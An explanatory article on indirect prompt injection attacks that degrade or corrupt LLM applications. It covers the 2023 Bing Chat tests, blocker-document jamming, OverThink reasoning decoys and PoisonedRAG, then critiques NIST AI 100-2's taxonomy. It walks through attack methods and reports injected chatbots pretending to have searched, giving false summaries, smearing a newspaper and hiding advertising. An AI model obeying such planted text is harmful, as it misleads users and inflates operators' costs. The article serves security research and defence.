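# Availability and integrity attacks on LLM applications through indirect prompt injection

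## How planted text disrupted Bing Chat in the 2023 tests

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on applications that rely on a large language model (LLM). These applications pass a user's request to the model, often with retrieved material, and return or act on the result. Examples include chatbots that search the web, email assistants and tools that answer questions about a company's files. In the attack, a third party places instructions in a web page, email or document that the application will later read. When the model follows those instructions, the person harmed is usually an innocent user.

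Attackers can use indirect prompt injection to steal data, but they can also use it to attack an application's availability or integrity. An availability attack stops, slows or disables a service, or makes it too expensive to run, for example by making the application refuse requests or stall. An integrity attack makes a system's answers or actions serve the attacker's aims while the system still appears to work, for example by making it give false answers.

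In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection and tested availability and integrity attacks, mainly on Bing Chat, the chatbot that Microsoft had added to its search engine in February 2023. The US standards agency NIST later drew on this work in its own classification.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Bing Chat sent its model, OpenAI's GPT-4, more than the user's question. Microsoft's *The new Bing*, an April 2023 description of the product, lists four inputs: the user's prompt, the recent conversation, the top search results and a "metaprompt", meaning Microsoft's standing instructions to the model. GPT-4 generated the reply from all four. Microsoft designed the metaprompt and the user's words to steer the answer, and the search results to supply facts to support it.

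Nothing inside the model enforced that division. In a 2025 article, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a language model only computes the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text so far and has no separate category for commands. In his example, a recruiter's application asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may treat that line as an instruction. Database programmers solved a similar problem long ago by passing values to the database engine in a form it never executes, but prompts have no equivalent.

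*ASIDE* (2025), which proposes a different model architecture, traces the gap to the first step of processing. An ordinary model converts a word into the same list of numbers whether the word comes from an instruction or from a quoted document. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) describes the same problem in the old telephone network, which callers could control by whistling certain tones because voices and control signals shared a line. This stopped working in the 1980s, when a new standard moved the signals to a separate channel.

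People first exploited the weakness through direct prompt injection, in which the person using the model types the adversarial instructions. Vice reported that Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, used it to make Bing Chat disclose its initial prompt and its internal codename, Sydney. Liu was the chatbot's user as well as its attacker. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is someone other than the user. This became practical once developers connected models to outside text.

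They did so in two main ways. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a design in which the application finds relevant documents and gives them to the model with the question. An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly and lets it use tools such as search, email or code. Either design gives a stranger's writing a path into the model's input, and Greshake and colleagues sorted the paths by how much the attacker has to do:

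- An attacker can publish the text and wait, on a website, in a social media post or in a code repository, perhaps using search-engine optimisation to push the page up the rankings.
- An attacker can send the text, for instance in an email that an assistant program will process.
- An attacker can get users to carry it in themselves, by slipping extra words into a passage that they copy from a website and paste into a chatbot.

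The planted text can also be short and harmless-looking, with an instruction to fetch a longer set of instructions from somewhere else.

In this threat model, the attacker only needs to put text where the application will read it. This requires no access to the model, no account with the service and no skill in machine learning. The target may be the general public, people who search for a certain topic, or the recipient of one email. If the attack wastes computing time, the intended victim may be the company that runs the model.

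### Mock applications and a live product

Greshake and colleagues tested both Bing Chat and mock applications that they had begun building on OpenAI models before Bing Chat existed. The mock applications were chat assistants that could search, open web pages, read and send email, consult an address book and keep notes. Their tools returned content the researchers had prepared, and none could reach a real website or mailbox. The team showed, among other things, that a malicious email could make an assistant forward it to every contact, and that an instruction saved in an assistant's notes could compromise it again in a later session. The attacks worked on the GPT-4 version even though its standing instructions included one to avoid prompt injections.

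The researchers tested the real Bing Chat product. Users could open it in a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser and, if they allowed it, the chatbot read the page on the screen. The researchers wrote their instructions into HTML comments, the parts of a page's source code that a browser does not display, in files on their own computers. They then opened a file, started a conversation in the sidebar and watched what Bing Chat did. An attacker could plant instructions in the same way on a public website.

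The availability tests and the tests of manipulated answers ran only on Bing Chat. The mock applications performed no real tasks, so they had no service to degrade.

In most of the tests described below, Bing Chat kept following the planted instructions for the rest of the conversation. At the time, it ended the session if a user typed a known "jailbreak", a prompt written to make a model break its rules, but it followed such prompts when they came from a web page. Greshake and colleagues inferred that Microsoft filtered users' input and the chatbot's output, but not text from outside sources. Many of the availability prompts would have been hard to filter anyway, because a request for pointless extra work contains nothing violent, hateful or illegal.

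### The availability tests

**Time-consuming background tasks.** The planted text instructed the model to complete a long task, hidden from the user, before answering any question. One version required a lot of pointless reading, and another a lot of pointless writing. Bing Chat often timed out without answering. Earlier researchers had slowed models down with "sponge examples", inputs that they optimised mathematically to consume as much computation as possible. This attack needed only a few sentences of plain English. The instruction worked like a loop in a computer program, in that the amount of work it caused did not depend on its length. Greshake and colleagues therefore doubted that a cap on input length would solve the problem.

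The muting attack used the special token that marks the end of a text. Twitter users had noticed that Bing Chat could not repeat this token and broke off when a sentence contained it, probably because the software treated it as a signal to stop. The planted instructions told the model to begin every sentence with the token, and Bing Chat then often returned a set of search links with no text. In a second version, the researchers had the model assemble the token from fragments so that a filter looking for the whole token would miss it.

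**Inhibiting capabilities.** The team tried to make the chatbot less useful with two separate prompts. In the first, they told the model never to search the web and to pretend that its answers came from a search. This often worked, "although not consistently". In the second, they told it to give short, uninformative answers, to say that it could not perform tasks such as summarising an article, and to mention technical difficulties if the user complained. For each prompt, the researchers showed the sabotaged conversation beside one with an unaltered Bing Chat. A user who saw only the sabotaged version would have had little reason to suspect an attacker, because a weak product also gives short, unhelpful answers.

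**Disrupting search queries.** This test assumed that the model wrote its own search terms. Microsoft's Jordi Ribas, quoted by Neowin, had described the product similarly, with a component that generated internal queries over several rounds. The planted text told the model to replace each letter of a query with a homoglyph, a different character that looks almost the same, before searching. The altered query looked normal when Bing Chat displayed it to the user, but it matched nothing useful in the index. In a conversation on 4 April 2023, the substitution left the digits of the year unchanged, and the first source Bing Chat cited was a website about dates and times.

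The chatbot sometimes made up an answer to the original question and cited the irrelevant page instead of reporting that it could not answer, especially in its "Creative" mode. Greshake and colleagues counted this under availability, although it looks like an integrity failure, because the attacker had set out to break the search function and the false answer was a by-product. Classifying attacks by their aim works for the researcher who wrote the prompt, but not for a user who sees only the false answer.

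**Disrupting search results.** The last test targeted the search results instead of the query. The planted text told the model to insert invisible characters inside every word of the results and to answer from the altered version. These characters split familiar words into unfamiliar pieces, which makes the text harder for a model to process, and inserting them also takes time. When asked to summarise an article, Bing Chat could guess the subject if the web address contained words that revealed it. Otherwise it might invent the summary, and one published screenshot shows a summary unrelated to the article. The researchers could see only the chatbot's output, so they could not establish whether the model inserted the characters or failed in some simpler way.

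### The integrity tests

In the integrity tests, Bing Chat kept answering, but the planted text changed its answers. The simplest prompt, adapted from a jailbreak already circulating online, told the model to play a deceitful character who gives wrong summaries. The attacker did not choose the falsehoods, so Greshake and colleagues called this an untargeted integrity attack. Bing Chat produced statements that contradicted the sources it cited or had nothing to do with them.

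To obtain **biased answers**, the team built on work by Perez and colleagues, who had found in 2022 that models trained on human feedback tend to repeat a user's political views back to them. The planted text contained a short biography of an imaginary liberal or conservative user and an instruction to give answers that such a person would agree with. The biographies listed interests such as healthcare and gun rights, but mentioned neither Donald Trump nor the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers then asked how Trump had handled the pandemic. Bing Chat called the response chaotic and misleading when given the liberal biography, but praised Trump's courage and decisive action when given the conservative one. The flattering answer cited CNN, the *New York Times* and CNBC, which would have badly misled a reader who judged it by its sources. The same pattern often appeared on other political topics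 and lasted through the session.

**Blocking a news source** produced the most elaborate behaviour. The planted text instructed the model to leave out anything from the *New York Times* and to cast doubt on the newspaper if the user asked about it. When the researchers requested a summary of US headlines, the summary omitted the newspaper, although it appeared among the links. When they asked about the newspaper, Bing Chat replied that it was known for misinformation and had lost its credibility. The planted text included no evidence for this, but when the researchers asked for some, the chatbot ran further searches and cited a Wikipedia article on controversies at the newspaper and the newspaper's own published corrections. In one session it also cited a report that Twitter had removed the newspaper's verification badge, which has no bearing on whether its journalism is reliable.

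In the test on Einstein's Nobel Prize, an easily checked fact, the planted instructions were never to mention the prize and to deny it if the user asked. Bing Chat denied that Einstein had won it. It also misreported an article that it summarised correctly without the planted text. Greshake and colleagues could not tell whether the planted text alone caused that error. The conversation already contained the chatbot's own false statements, which went back to the model as input with each new question and may have contributed to the error.

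To test **undisclosed advertising**, the researchers planted text telling the model to favour one camera maker whenever a user asked which camera to buy, and to present the recommendation as the impartial result of a search. They published the prompt with screenshots of Bing Chat's output. They compared the method to search-engine optimisation, with the difference that the user sees one confident recommendation instead of a list of competing links. They also considered automated defamation, in which planted text makes a chatbot spread lies about a named person. They thought this was already feasible but chose not to demonstrate it.

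### How far the evidence goes

Greshake and colleagues reported no attack success rate, the share of trials in which an attack has its intended effect. They described their results as "often" or "sometimes" and included screenshots. They explained that a chat changes course from one reply to the next, so a proper measurement would have to cover how often users' opening questions trigger the planted text, how well the manipulation survives follow-up questions, and how results vary over repeated runs, wordings and topics. They left that to later work. They said the prompts were easy to write and often worked on the first attempt, and they left their spelling mistakes in the prompts to show this.

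The missing numbers matter more for some tests than for others. A chatbot that returns bare links, or denies that someone won a Nobel Prize, is clearly following the planted instructions. An invented summary is weaker evidence because Bing Chat also made things up when no one was attacking it. Microsoft warned in its description that answers might contain information found in none of the sources. To separate the attack's effect from the ordinary error rate, we need to compare attacked sessions with sessions free of planted text. The study includes only a handful of such comparisons, each based on single conversations.

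Greshake and colleagues planted nothing on the public web, because other people's chatbots might have picked it up, and they informed OpenAI and Microsoft of their findings. Their Bing Chat tests therefore covered only the last stage of the attack, in which the sidebar reads a page that is already open. An attacker who relies on search must first get a page to rank for the right query, and the search engine must then include the planted passage in the text it passes to the model. The researchers believed that this would work, and pointed to people who had put instructions for chatbots on their personal pages and seen an effect. They had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot or to ChatGPT's plugins, so they could not say how other commercial products would behave. On GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, their injections worked in small examples but were much less effective inside larger programs.

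Nobody can rerun the Bing Chat tests exactly. The researchers published their prompts, but outsiders had no control over the model's settings, the search results changed constantly, and Microsoft said it was changing the product every day. The researchers also suggested defenses, such as filtering instructions out of retrieved text, but tested none of them, so their effectiveness is uncertain too. *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023) was formally published on 30 November, two weeks after Microsoft (2023) renamed Bing Chat, the paper's main test subject, as Microsoft Copilot. In August 2026, the company began to merge that consumer product with its workplace version, as Herrera (2026) reported in *Microsoft begins to merge consumer and enterprise Copilot apps*.

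The results therefore describe one product in the spring of 2023 and don't show how its successor, Copilot, would respond. Copilot reads more text written by strangers. According to Engadget's *Microsoft is retiring Copilot Mode on Edge*, the version now built into Microsoft's browser can draw on every tab the user has open.

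## Three later experiments: refused answers, inflated costs and false answers

The Bing Chat tests showed that planted text could make an application refuse, stall or give false answers, but not how often. Three later groups of researchers each measured one kind of harm. They used test systems they controlled, so they could run the same set of many questions with and without planted text and compare the results.

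### Refused answers: blocker documents

In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) tested whether a single document could stop a RAG system from answering a chosen question. They called the attack "jamming" and the planted text a blocker document. Because the system refuses to answer instead of giving a false answer, users have nothing to fact-check. A business owner might use a blocker document to keep bad reviews out of AI-generated summaries, or an employee might use one to hide customer complaints.

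The attacker in this study can add one document to the database and edit it repeatedly, as people can on many review sites. The attacker can also put questions to the system and read its replies, but does not know which models it uses and cannot change other people's documents. The attacker must know the exact wording of the question, which is realistic when an application sends fixed questions, for example to fill in a standard form, but less so for a public chatbot. When Shafran and colleagues reworded the questions, their blockers prevented answers to at most 16% of them.

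A RAG system finds documents by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It converts the question into an embedding and retrieves the documents with the closest embeddings, five in most of these tests. A blocker document opens with a copy of the target question, which brings the document's embedding close to the question's. The system retrieved over 97% of the blockers for their target questions and never retrieved one for a different question. The rest of the blocker has to stop the model from answering, even though the other four documents may contain the answer.

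Shafran and colleagues wrote this blocking part by trial and error:

1. They chose a refusal to aim for, such as a statement that the documents did not contain enough information, and started with a row of 50 exclamation marks.
2. They picked one of the 50 positions at random and tried 32 different tokens there. For each version, they put the target question to the system and recorded the reply.
3. They used a separate embedding model to find the reply closest in meaning to the chosen refusal, kept the version that had produced it, and repeated the process.

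The search needed only the system's replies. It took 160 rounds on average, or more than 5,000 queries per blocker. The operator of a real service might notice so many identical questions, and the service would have to re-index the document after every edit. The finished text was usually a string of unrelated word fragments, which made it easy to detect.

The main tests used six small open models from 2023 and 2024, all versions of Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Vicuna and Mistral with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The researchers took 100 questions from each of two standard collections, Natural Questions (with 2.6 million Wikipedia texts) and MS MARCO (with 8.8 million web texts). They counted a question as jammed if the system answered it, rightly or wrongly, before they added the blocker but not afterwards. The jamming rate ranged from 28% for Mistral 7B on MS MARCO to 73% for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural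 Questions. They also tried a much simpler blocker, an instruction to ignore the other documents and refuse to answer. It jammed up to 90% of questions in some settings but fewer than 10% in others.

Blockers made for one model rarely worked on another. They jammed at most 19% of questions on the other small models, and at most 13% on eight larger ones, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5. An attacker would therefore usually have to run the search on the target system itself. Shafran and colleagues tried this with ten questions per model, and jammed three on GPT-4o-mini, one on GPT-4o and three on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Those samples are too small to give a reliable rate, and results from 2023 and 2024 models may not hold for current ones.

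The study also linked higher safety scores with greater vulnerability. Llama 2 7B was the easiest model to jam, and it had the best overall score of three 7B models on DecodingTrust, a benchmark that covers toxicity, privacy and other aspects of trustworthiness. A plausible reason is that attackers can exploit a model's readiness to refuse risky requests. But the comparison covered only three models, and the benchmark had scored a different version of one of them. Shafran and colleagues found no such correlation on other safety benchmarks.

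### Inflated costs: OverThink

An attacker can also raise the cost of an answer without changing it. Reasoning models generate reasoning tokens before they answer, and providers often charge for these tokens even though they hide them. In *OVERTHINK*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) planted decoy problems in material that the models read. The model solved the decoy in its hidden reasoning and then answered the user's question as usual. In the Bing Chat tests, pointless background work often caused a timeout, which a user would notice. In the *OVERTHINK* attack, the user gets a correct answer and often pays a flat fee, so the extra cost falls on the company running the application.

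The attacker needs control of a source that the application reads, such as a web page or code repository, and query access to the target model or a similar one to test decoys. Problems that people find hard do not always make the best decoys. Across three early reasoning models, a Sudoku puzzle took an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens, while problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took 8,923. Kumar and colleagues suggested that models spend longest on tasks with many small steps that they can check, because they keep going back to correct themselves.

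As decoys, the researchers mainly used Markov decision processes, in which the solver calculates the long-term value of each state of a system from the available rewards. They had a language model write variations on the most successful decoys and kept those that produced the most reasoning. They also had to keep the decoy out of the answer. Simply telling the model to solve the problem but hide the solution tended to fail, so they gave it a pretext, such as using the solution to choose one inconspicuous word in its reply.

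In one example, the user asks what year the first human landed on Mars, and the application supplies a Wikipedia article about human missions to the planet. With the original article, the model used 384 reasoning tokens. Adding a general-purpose decoy raised the count to 10,624, or 27.7 times as many, and the model still answered correctly that nobody has landed on Mars. A landing simulation disguised as part of the article raised the count to 5,888. Kumar and colleagues do not say which model produced these figures.

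Suppose the application pays $10 per million tokens, the price they give for GPT-5. The reasoning then costs about 0.4 cents per question without the decoy and 10.6 cents with it. For a million such questions, the bill would rise from $3,840 to $106,240. The extra cost of one answer is small, so the damage depends on how many questions lead the application to the altered page.

OpenAI's o1 had the largest proportional increase in the question-answering tests. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, its average reasoning rose from 160 tokens to 7,440, a factor of 46. On FreshQA, where the application supplied much longer Wikipedia articles, it rose from 570 tokens to 7,150, a factor of 13. The decoy added a similar number of tokens in both cases, but the factor was larger on SQuAD because o1 used fewer reasoning tokens there without the attack. The same general-purpose attack increased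 GPT-5's reasoning by a factor of 20 on SQuAD and 6 on FreshQA. A decoy optimised further and tailored to each article raised GPT-5's average on FreshQA to about 15,500 tokens.

The answers mostly stayed correct on these two sets. On FreshQA, the general-purpose decoy changed accuracy by no more than five percentage points on any of the nine models tested. Some models did worse on MuSR, a set of harder puzzles that require several steps of deduction. Claude 3.7's accuracy on murder mysteries fell from 80% to 66%. The attack also lengthened DeepSeek-R1's reasoning much less on MuSR, at most doubling it.

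Unlike blocker documents, the decoys transferred well between models. Decoys optimised on o1 increased DeepSeek-R1's reasoning by a factor of 12, slightly more than those optimised on DeepSeek-R1 itself. Decoys probably transfer better because they are problems that any reasoning model can work on, while a blocker is a string of fragments fitted to one system's responses.

For the 2026 revision of their paper, Kumar and colleagues also tested coding agents on small programming tasks, such as writing a blackjack game. They hid decoys in README files, in code and in skill files, which hold instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Skill files had the strongest effect on all three agents:

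| Agent and model | Reasoning tokens without decoy | With decoy in skill file | Multiple |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenCode, Kimi K2.6 | 722 | 9,175 | 12.7 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 186 | 795 | 4.3 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 225 | 622 | 2.8 |

The paper's abstract gives a maximum multiple of 17 for coding agents, but the highest in its results table is 12.7. Every finished program passed its tests. Hidden reasoning accounted for only part of the extra cost for Codex and Claude Code. Their output tokens roughly quadrupled, to about 10,000, as the agents wrote more files to solve the decoy. When the decoy was in the code instead, Claude Code's reasoning barely changed.

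Newer models were not more resistant. Under attack, Claude 3.7 used 1,710 reasoning tokens on average, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used 3,900. For OpenAI's models, the average rose from 2,180 for o3-mini to about 3,600 for GPT-5.

### False answers: PoisonedRAG

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested an integrity attack in which the attacker picks a question and the false answer they want the system to give. This attacker has less access than Shafran and colleagues' attacker. In the main version, they cannot read the database or query the retrieval model or the language model. However, they plant five texts for each question instead of one.

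Each text begins with a copy of the question, a technique that Shafran and colleagues later adopted for their blockers. The rest is a passage of about 30 words, written by GPT-4, that presents the false answer as fact. In one example, the false claim is that Tim Cook has left Apple to run OpenAI. The researchers checked each passage by having a model answer the question from that passage alone, and generated a new one if the false answer did not appear. They needed about two attempts on average.

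Zou and colleagues distinguish their method from prompt injection because these passages contain no instructions. Shafran and colleagues, however, count all RAG poisoning as indirect prompt injection. On Natural Questions, planted "facts" succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 62% for planted instructions to give the false answer.

That 97% success rate was measured on 100 questions put to Google's PaLM 2, with five planted texts per question in a database of 2,681,468 genuine ones. The size of the database offered little protection because the model received only the five texts closest to the question, and nearly all of those were planted. The attack was just as effective against a chatbot with 21 million Wikipedia texts, succeeding on 94% to 100% of questions. The success rate fell when the system retrieved more than five texts, since some of them then had to be genuine. It was also lower,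 at 52% to 72%, against an agent that could search several times before answering.

Two groups repeated the attack on newer models. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reused the original five texts but had the system retrieve ten documents. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) planted only one text among the five retrieved. The table shows the attack success rate without any defense. HotpotQA, the third set of questions, requires the system to combine facts from different articles.

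| Test | Model | Texts planted / retrieved | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Zou and colleagues | Llama 2 13B | 5 / 5 | 95% | 98% | 91% |
| Jiao and colleagues | Llama 2 13B | 5 / 10 | 80% | 77% | 87% |
| Jiao and colleagues | GPT-4o | 5 / 10 | 40% | 30% | 23% |
| Zhurekbay and colleagues | GPT-4o | 1 / 5 | 33% | 44% | 25% |
| Zhurekbay and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 1 / 5 | 55% | 66% | 40% |
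| Zhurekbay and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 1 / 5 | 46% | 46% | 30% |

The original rates do not carry over to newer models. Retrieving ten documents instead of five explains only part of the drop, because with ten documents Llama 2 still gave the false answer to most questions and GPT-4o did not. Resistance has not improved steadily, since GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-4o in the one-text test. In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), which covers 15 other RAG poisoning scenarios, the number of successful attacks ranged from seven on GPT-5.3 to 14 on Llama 4.

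Attackers have also improved their texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, which is limited to one planted text per question. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested a version whose text presents the correct answer as out of date and the false one as a recent update. It succeeded on 69% to 91% of questions with GPT-5.5, far more than the one-text version of PoisonedRAG. This kind of claim may be hard for a model to reject because the model's own knowledge could be out of date.

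All the rates in the table count an attack as successful if the false answer appears anywhere in the reply, even if the model mentions it only to reject it. Zou and colleagues checked this method by hand and found that it made little difference in their five-text tests. With GPT-4 on Natural Questions, for example, the rate fell from 97% to 92%. The difference is larger when genuine documents sit beside a single planted text. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) planted one PoisonedRAG text per question and found the false answer in 60 of 100 replies on HotpotQA. A second language model, used as a judge, classed only 35 of the 100 replies as endorsing the false answer and nine as uncertain. The one-text rates for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 may be too high for the same reason.

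In all three experiments, the researchers supplied the planted text to their own test systems, so the results do not show how common such attacks are on the public web. Planted instructions on a live page are evidence that someone attempted an attack. To show harm, an investigator would also need evidence that an application read the page and that the text changed its answer, stopped it from answering or increased its costs.

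## How NIST AI 100-2 classifies the attacks

The researchers who ran these experiments chose their own names for their attacks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) provides a common vocabulary in NIST AI 100-2, a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, which is the study of attacks that exploit the way AI systems depend on data. The report covers image classifiers and corrupted training data as well as LLM applications. It sorts attacks in several ways, including by the attacker's access and knowledge, but its chapter on indirect prompt injection is organised by the attacker's goal.

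Apostol Vassilev (2025), the lead author of NIST AI 100-2, called it a "foundational standard" in the slides *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, but it has no legal force and NIST describes its guidance as voluntary.

NIST has finished two editions of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, one in January 2024 (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024) and one in March 2025 (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The first is numbered AI 100-2e2023, despite its 2024 completion date. The March 2025 edition remains current until NIST finalises a later draft, which it released on 9 November 2026 for public comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026). Hamin (2026) and four co-authors, including Vassilev, wrote the draft, which keeps the title and builds on the AI 100-2 series but has a new number, SP 2400-102. It concentrates on agents and adds a separate index of attacks on them.

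### The goals

In the 2025 edition, an attacker who targets availability tries to disrupt other people's or programs' "timely and consistent access" to a system's outputs or functions. An attacker who targets integrity tries to make the system fail at its intended task and produce output that suits the attacker. An attacker who targets privacy seeks restricted information, such as the contents of a RAG database. NIST AI 100-2 adds a fourth goal, misuse enablement, which means getting around the technical limits a system's owner has placed on its use.

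NIST AI 100-2 defines each type of attack by the attacker's goal, which separates harms that a list of techniques would group together. The same few lines of text planted on a web page could be written to stop a chatbot from answering or to make it give false answers, and those harms call for different responses. When a chatbot stops answering, its users know that they need to look elsewhere. If it has given false answers, its operator has to find out who received them and what those people did with them.

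### From four goals to three

In the 2024 edition, Vassilev and colleagues listed availability, integrity, privacy and abuse as the four goals of indirect prompt injection. They defined abuse as an attacker repurposing a system "to achieve their own objectives", which describes almost any attack. As a result, they listed wrong summaries and disinformation under both integrity and abuse. They put the test in which Bing Chat denied Einstein's Nobel Prize under abuse and labelled it "historical distortion", although it is hard to see how that differs from disinformation. They listed fraud and malware only under abuse.

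The 2025 edition names three goals for indirect injection and drops abuse. Most of its contents moved to integrity:

| Harm | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | Integrity and abuse | Integrity |
| Fraud, such as fake login pages | Abuse | Integrity |
| Links to malware | Abuse | Integrity |
| Emails that spread the injection to other assistants | Abuse | Integrity |

Vassilev and colleagues broadened the integrity category in 2025. In 2024, they had limited it to attacks on the model's main task, such as summarising an article, and contrasted these with the more common attacks that make a model perform a malicious side task. In 2025, they also included attacks that make an agent carry out an attacker's task "instead of (or in addition to)" the user's, so the category could now cover an unauthorised payment as well as a false summary.

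Misuse enablement is a narrower category than abuse was. Its only entry in the 2025 index is prompt injection, under the number that the main text gives to direct prompting attacks. This division is sensible because a user who jailbreaks a chatbot wants something its owner forbids, while a stranger who plants text on a web page usually wants to make the chatbot act against its user. The techniques overlap, though. Vassilev and colleagues list jailbreaking among the methods for indirect integrity attacks because planted text can use the same tricks to override an application's standing instructions.

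### Where the Bing Chat tests went

The 2025 edition cites only Greshake and colleagues' paper for every availability technique it lists under indirect injection. That part of the taxonomy is therefore based on tests of one product in early 2023, and those tests produced no success rates. The table shows where each test appears. The integrity entries in the 2025 column are examples from the text, because that edition's named integrity techniques describe something else.

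| Bing Chat test | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Long tasks before answering | Availability: time-consuming background tasks | Availability: time-consuming background tasks |
| End-of-text token | Availability: muting | Availability: disruptive output formatting |
| Ban on searching | Availability: inhibiting capabilities | Availability: inhibiting capabilities |
| Lookalike characters in search queries | Availability: disrupting input or output | Availability: disruptive output formatting |
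| Invisible characters in search results | Availability: disrupting input or output | No specific entry |
| Wrong summaries | Integrity and abuse | Integrity: arbitrarily incorrect summaries |
| Denial of Einstein's prize | Abuse: historical distortion | Integrity: attacker-specified information |
| Blocked newspaper | Abuse: manipulation | Integrity: hidden sources |
| Politically biased answers | Abuse: marginally related context prompting | No specific entry |
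| Undisclosed advertising | No specific entry | Integrity: fraudulent recommendations (closest match) |

The integrity techniques named in the 2025 edition are jailbreaking, execution triggers (strings that researchers optimise to make a model obey the text around them), knowledge base poisoning, injection hiding and self-propagating injections. Most of these are ways to get planted text into a system and make the model follow it, whereas the availability techniques are things the planted text tells the model to do. One attack can therefore use techniques from both lists. For example, Greshake and colleagues hid their instructions in HTML comments for the availability tests too, although injection hiding is listed only under integrity.

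NIST's descriptions also differ from the paper in places. Both editions describe the homoglyph attack as replacing characters in retrieved text, which then disrupts calls to other software. In the paper, the model altered the search query before sending it, and a separate test targeted the retrieved text with invisible characters. The 2024 edition mentions corrupted search results as an alternative, but the 2025 edition does not. Someone using NIST's description to detect the homoglyph attack would inspect the text returned by the search engine and miss the altered query.

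In NIST's account of inhibiting capabilities, the planted text tells the model that it may not use a certain tool, such as search. The account omits that Greshake and colleagues' prompt also told the model to pretend that it had searched. This matters for classification because a chatbot that fakes a search, instead of reporting that it cannot search, has lost a function and is also deceiving its user about where the answer came from.

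### The identifiers

The 2025 edition introduced an index with an identifier for each class of attack, such as NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection. Vassilev expected people to use the index to refer precisely to attacks and mitigations, to build products that check compliance, and to teach university courses. The two-digit numbers stand for broad categories: .01 is availability, .02 integrity, .03 privacy and .04 misuse. Supply chain attacks are .05, although a supply chain is a route into a system that an attacker could use for any of the other four purposes.

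The three-digit numbers identify particular kinds of attack and do not reliably indicate the attacker's goal. Indirect prompt injection is always .015, and the index lists it under availability, integrity and privacy. If a company logs an incident only as .015, its record shows the method of attack but not the resulting harm.

NIST AI 100-2 numbers attacks more finely in its main text than in its index. The main text labels availability attacks through indirect injection .016 and time-consuming background tasks .017, but neither number appears in the index. It labels the integrity section .027, which is the index's number for "misaligned outputs". Inhibiting capabilities and disruptive output formatting have no numbers of their own.

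In June 2025, NIST added a notice to the edition's web page about an error on page x, the first page of the index, and mentioned changes planned for a future revision. Developers whose software uses the identifiers should check for that correction. Citing the edition and the technique's name along with its number would keep a reference clear if the numbering changed.

### Cases near the boundary

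Bing Chat sometimes invented an answer when swapped characters disrupted its search. Under NIST's definitions, this is an availability attack, and Greshake and colleagues classified it the same way. An integrity attack produces output that suits the attacker, but this attacker did not care what answer the chatbot invented.

NIST counts a request for arbitrary wrong summaries as an integrity attack, even though that attacker, like the one who planted the character-swapping text, did not choose the falsehoods. The only difference is that the attacker who asked for wrong summaries wanted the answers to be false. If someone else planted the same character-swapping text to mislead people, it would be an integrity attack instead of an availability attack. Investigators can sometimes infer the aim from planted text, for example when it tells the model to lie. This text describes only a change of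 spelling, so an investigator who found it could not be sure of the aim.

The blocker documents of Shafran and colleagues are meant to stop a system from answering, which fits the definition of an availability attack. However, NIST describes these attacks as injecting prompts, and an optimised blocker contains no human-readable instruction.

NIST's own examples suggest that a blocker can count as indirect prompt injection even though it contains no instructions. NIST places PoisonedRAG in the chapter on indirect prompt injection, and its passages contain no instructions either. Knowledge base poisoning, the technique that covers PoisonedRAG, also best describes a blocker, but NIST lists it only under integrity. To classify a blocker correctly, a reader has to take the goal from the availability list and the technique from the integrity list.

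The goal behind a blocker can also be debatable. If the employee who wants to hide customer complaints plants a document that makes the system refuse to summarise them, the attack is on availability. If the document makes the system leave the complaints out of its summary, NIST would call it an integrity attack, because hiding sources is one of its integrity examples. The employee wants the same thing in both cases, so "goal" in the taxonomy therefore means the immediate effect the attacker seeks on the system, not the reason for seeking it.

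Attacks that make an answer costly but leave it correct fit NIST's categories least well. The decoy problems in the *OVERTHINK* attack match NIST's description of a time-consuming background task almost exactly, and on that basis the attack belongs under availability. The answer is usually right, so integrity is mostly intact. The attack may slow access, and a long enough delay would make access no longer "timely". If the delay is short, the main harm is a higher bill, and the 2025 definition of availability does not mention cost.

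The 2024 edition (Vassilev et al.) covered this case a little better. It counted inputs that "cause increased computation" among availability violations and compared them with sponge examples, which it called an energy-latency attack. The 2025 index still lists energy-latency attacks, but only under predictive AI, the part of the taxonomy for systems such as classifiers. The omission matters more with reasoning models because an application can now spend many times the usual amount on an answer that looks normal. If availability violations included making a service too expensive to run, the category would cover the attack from the start, before the operator exhausts its budget and has to restrict or close the service.

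### What the goal leaves out

An attack's goal does not identify its victim. NIST notes that indirect injection often harms the system's primary user, but the main victim of *OVERTHINK* is usually the company that pays for the model. A blocker can harm both the person who asked the question and the reviewers whose complaints disappear. A log could list all of these as availability attacks.

Classifying an attack by its goal also doesn't show what access the attacker needs. NIST AI 100-2 covers access separately, under capabilities, and ties indirect injection to "resource control", the ability to change documents or web pages that a system will read. The main version of PoisonedRAG requires only this control, but the attacker in the blocker study also had to send the system thousands of questions. NIST calls this "query access" but associates it with direct prompting and with attempts to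 extract a model or its instructions. A security team that read only the chapter on indirect injection might not think to look for an attacker among its own users.

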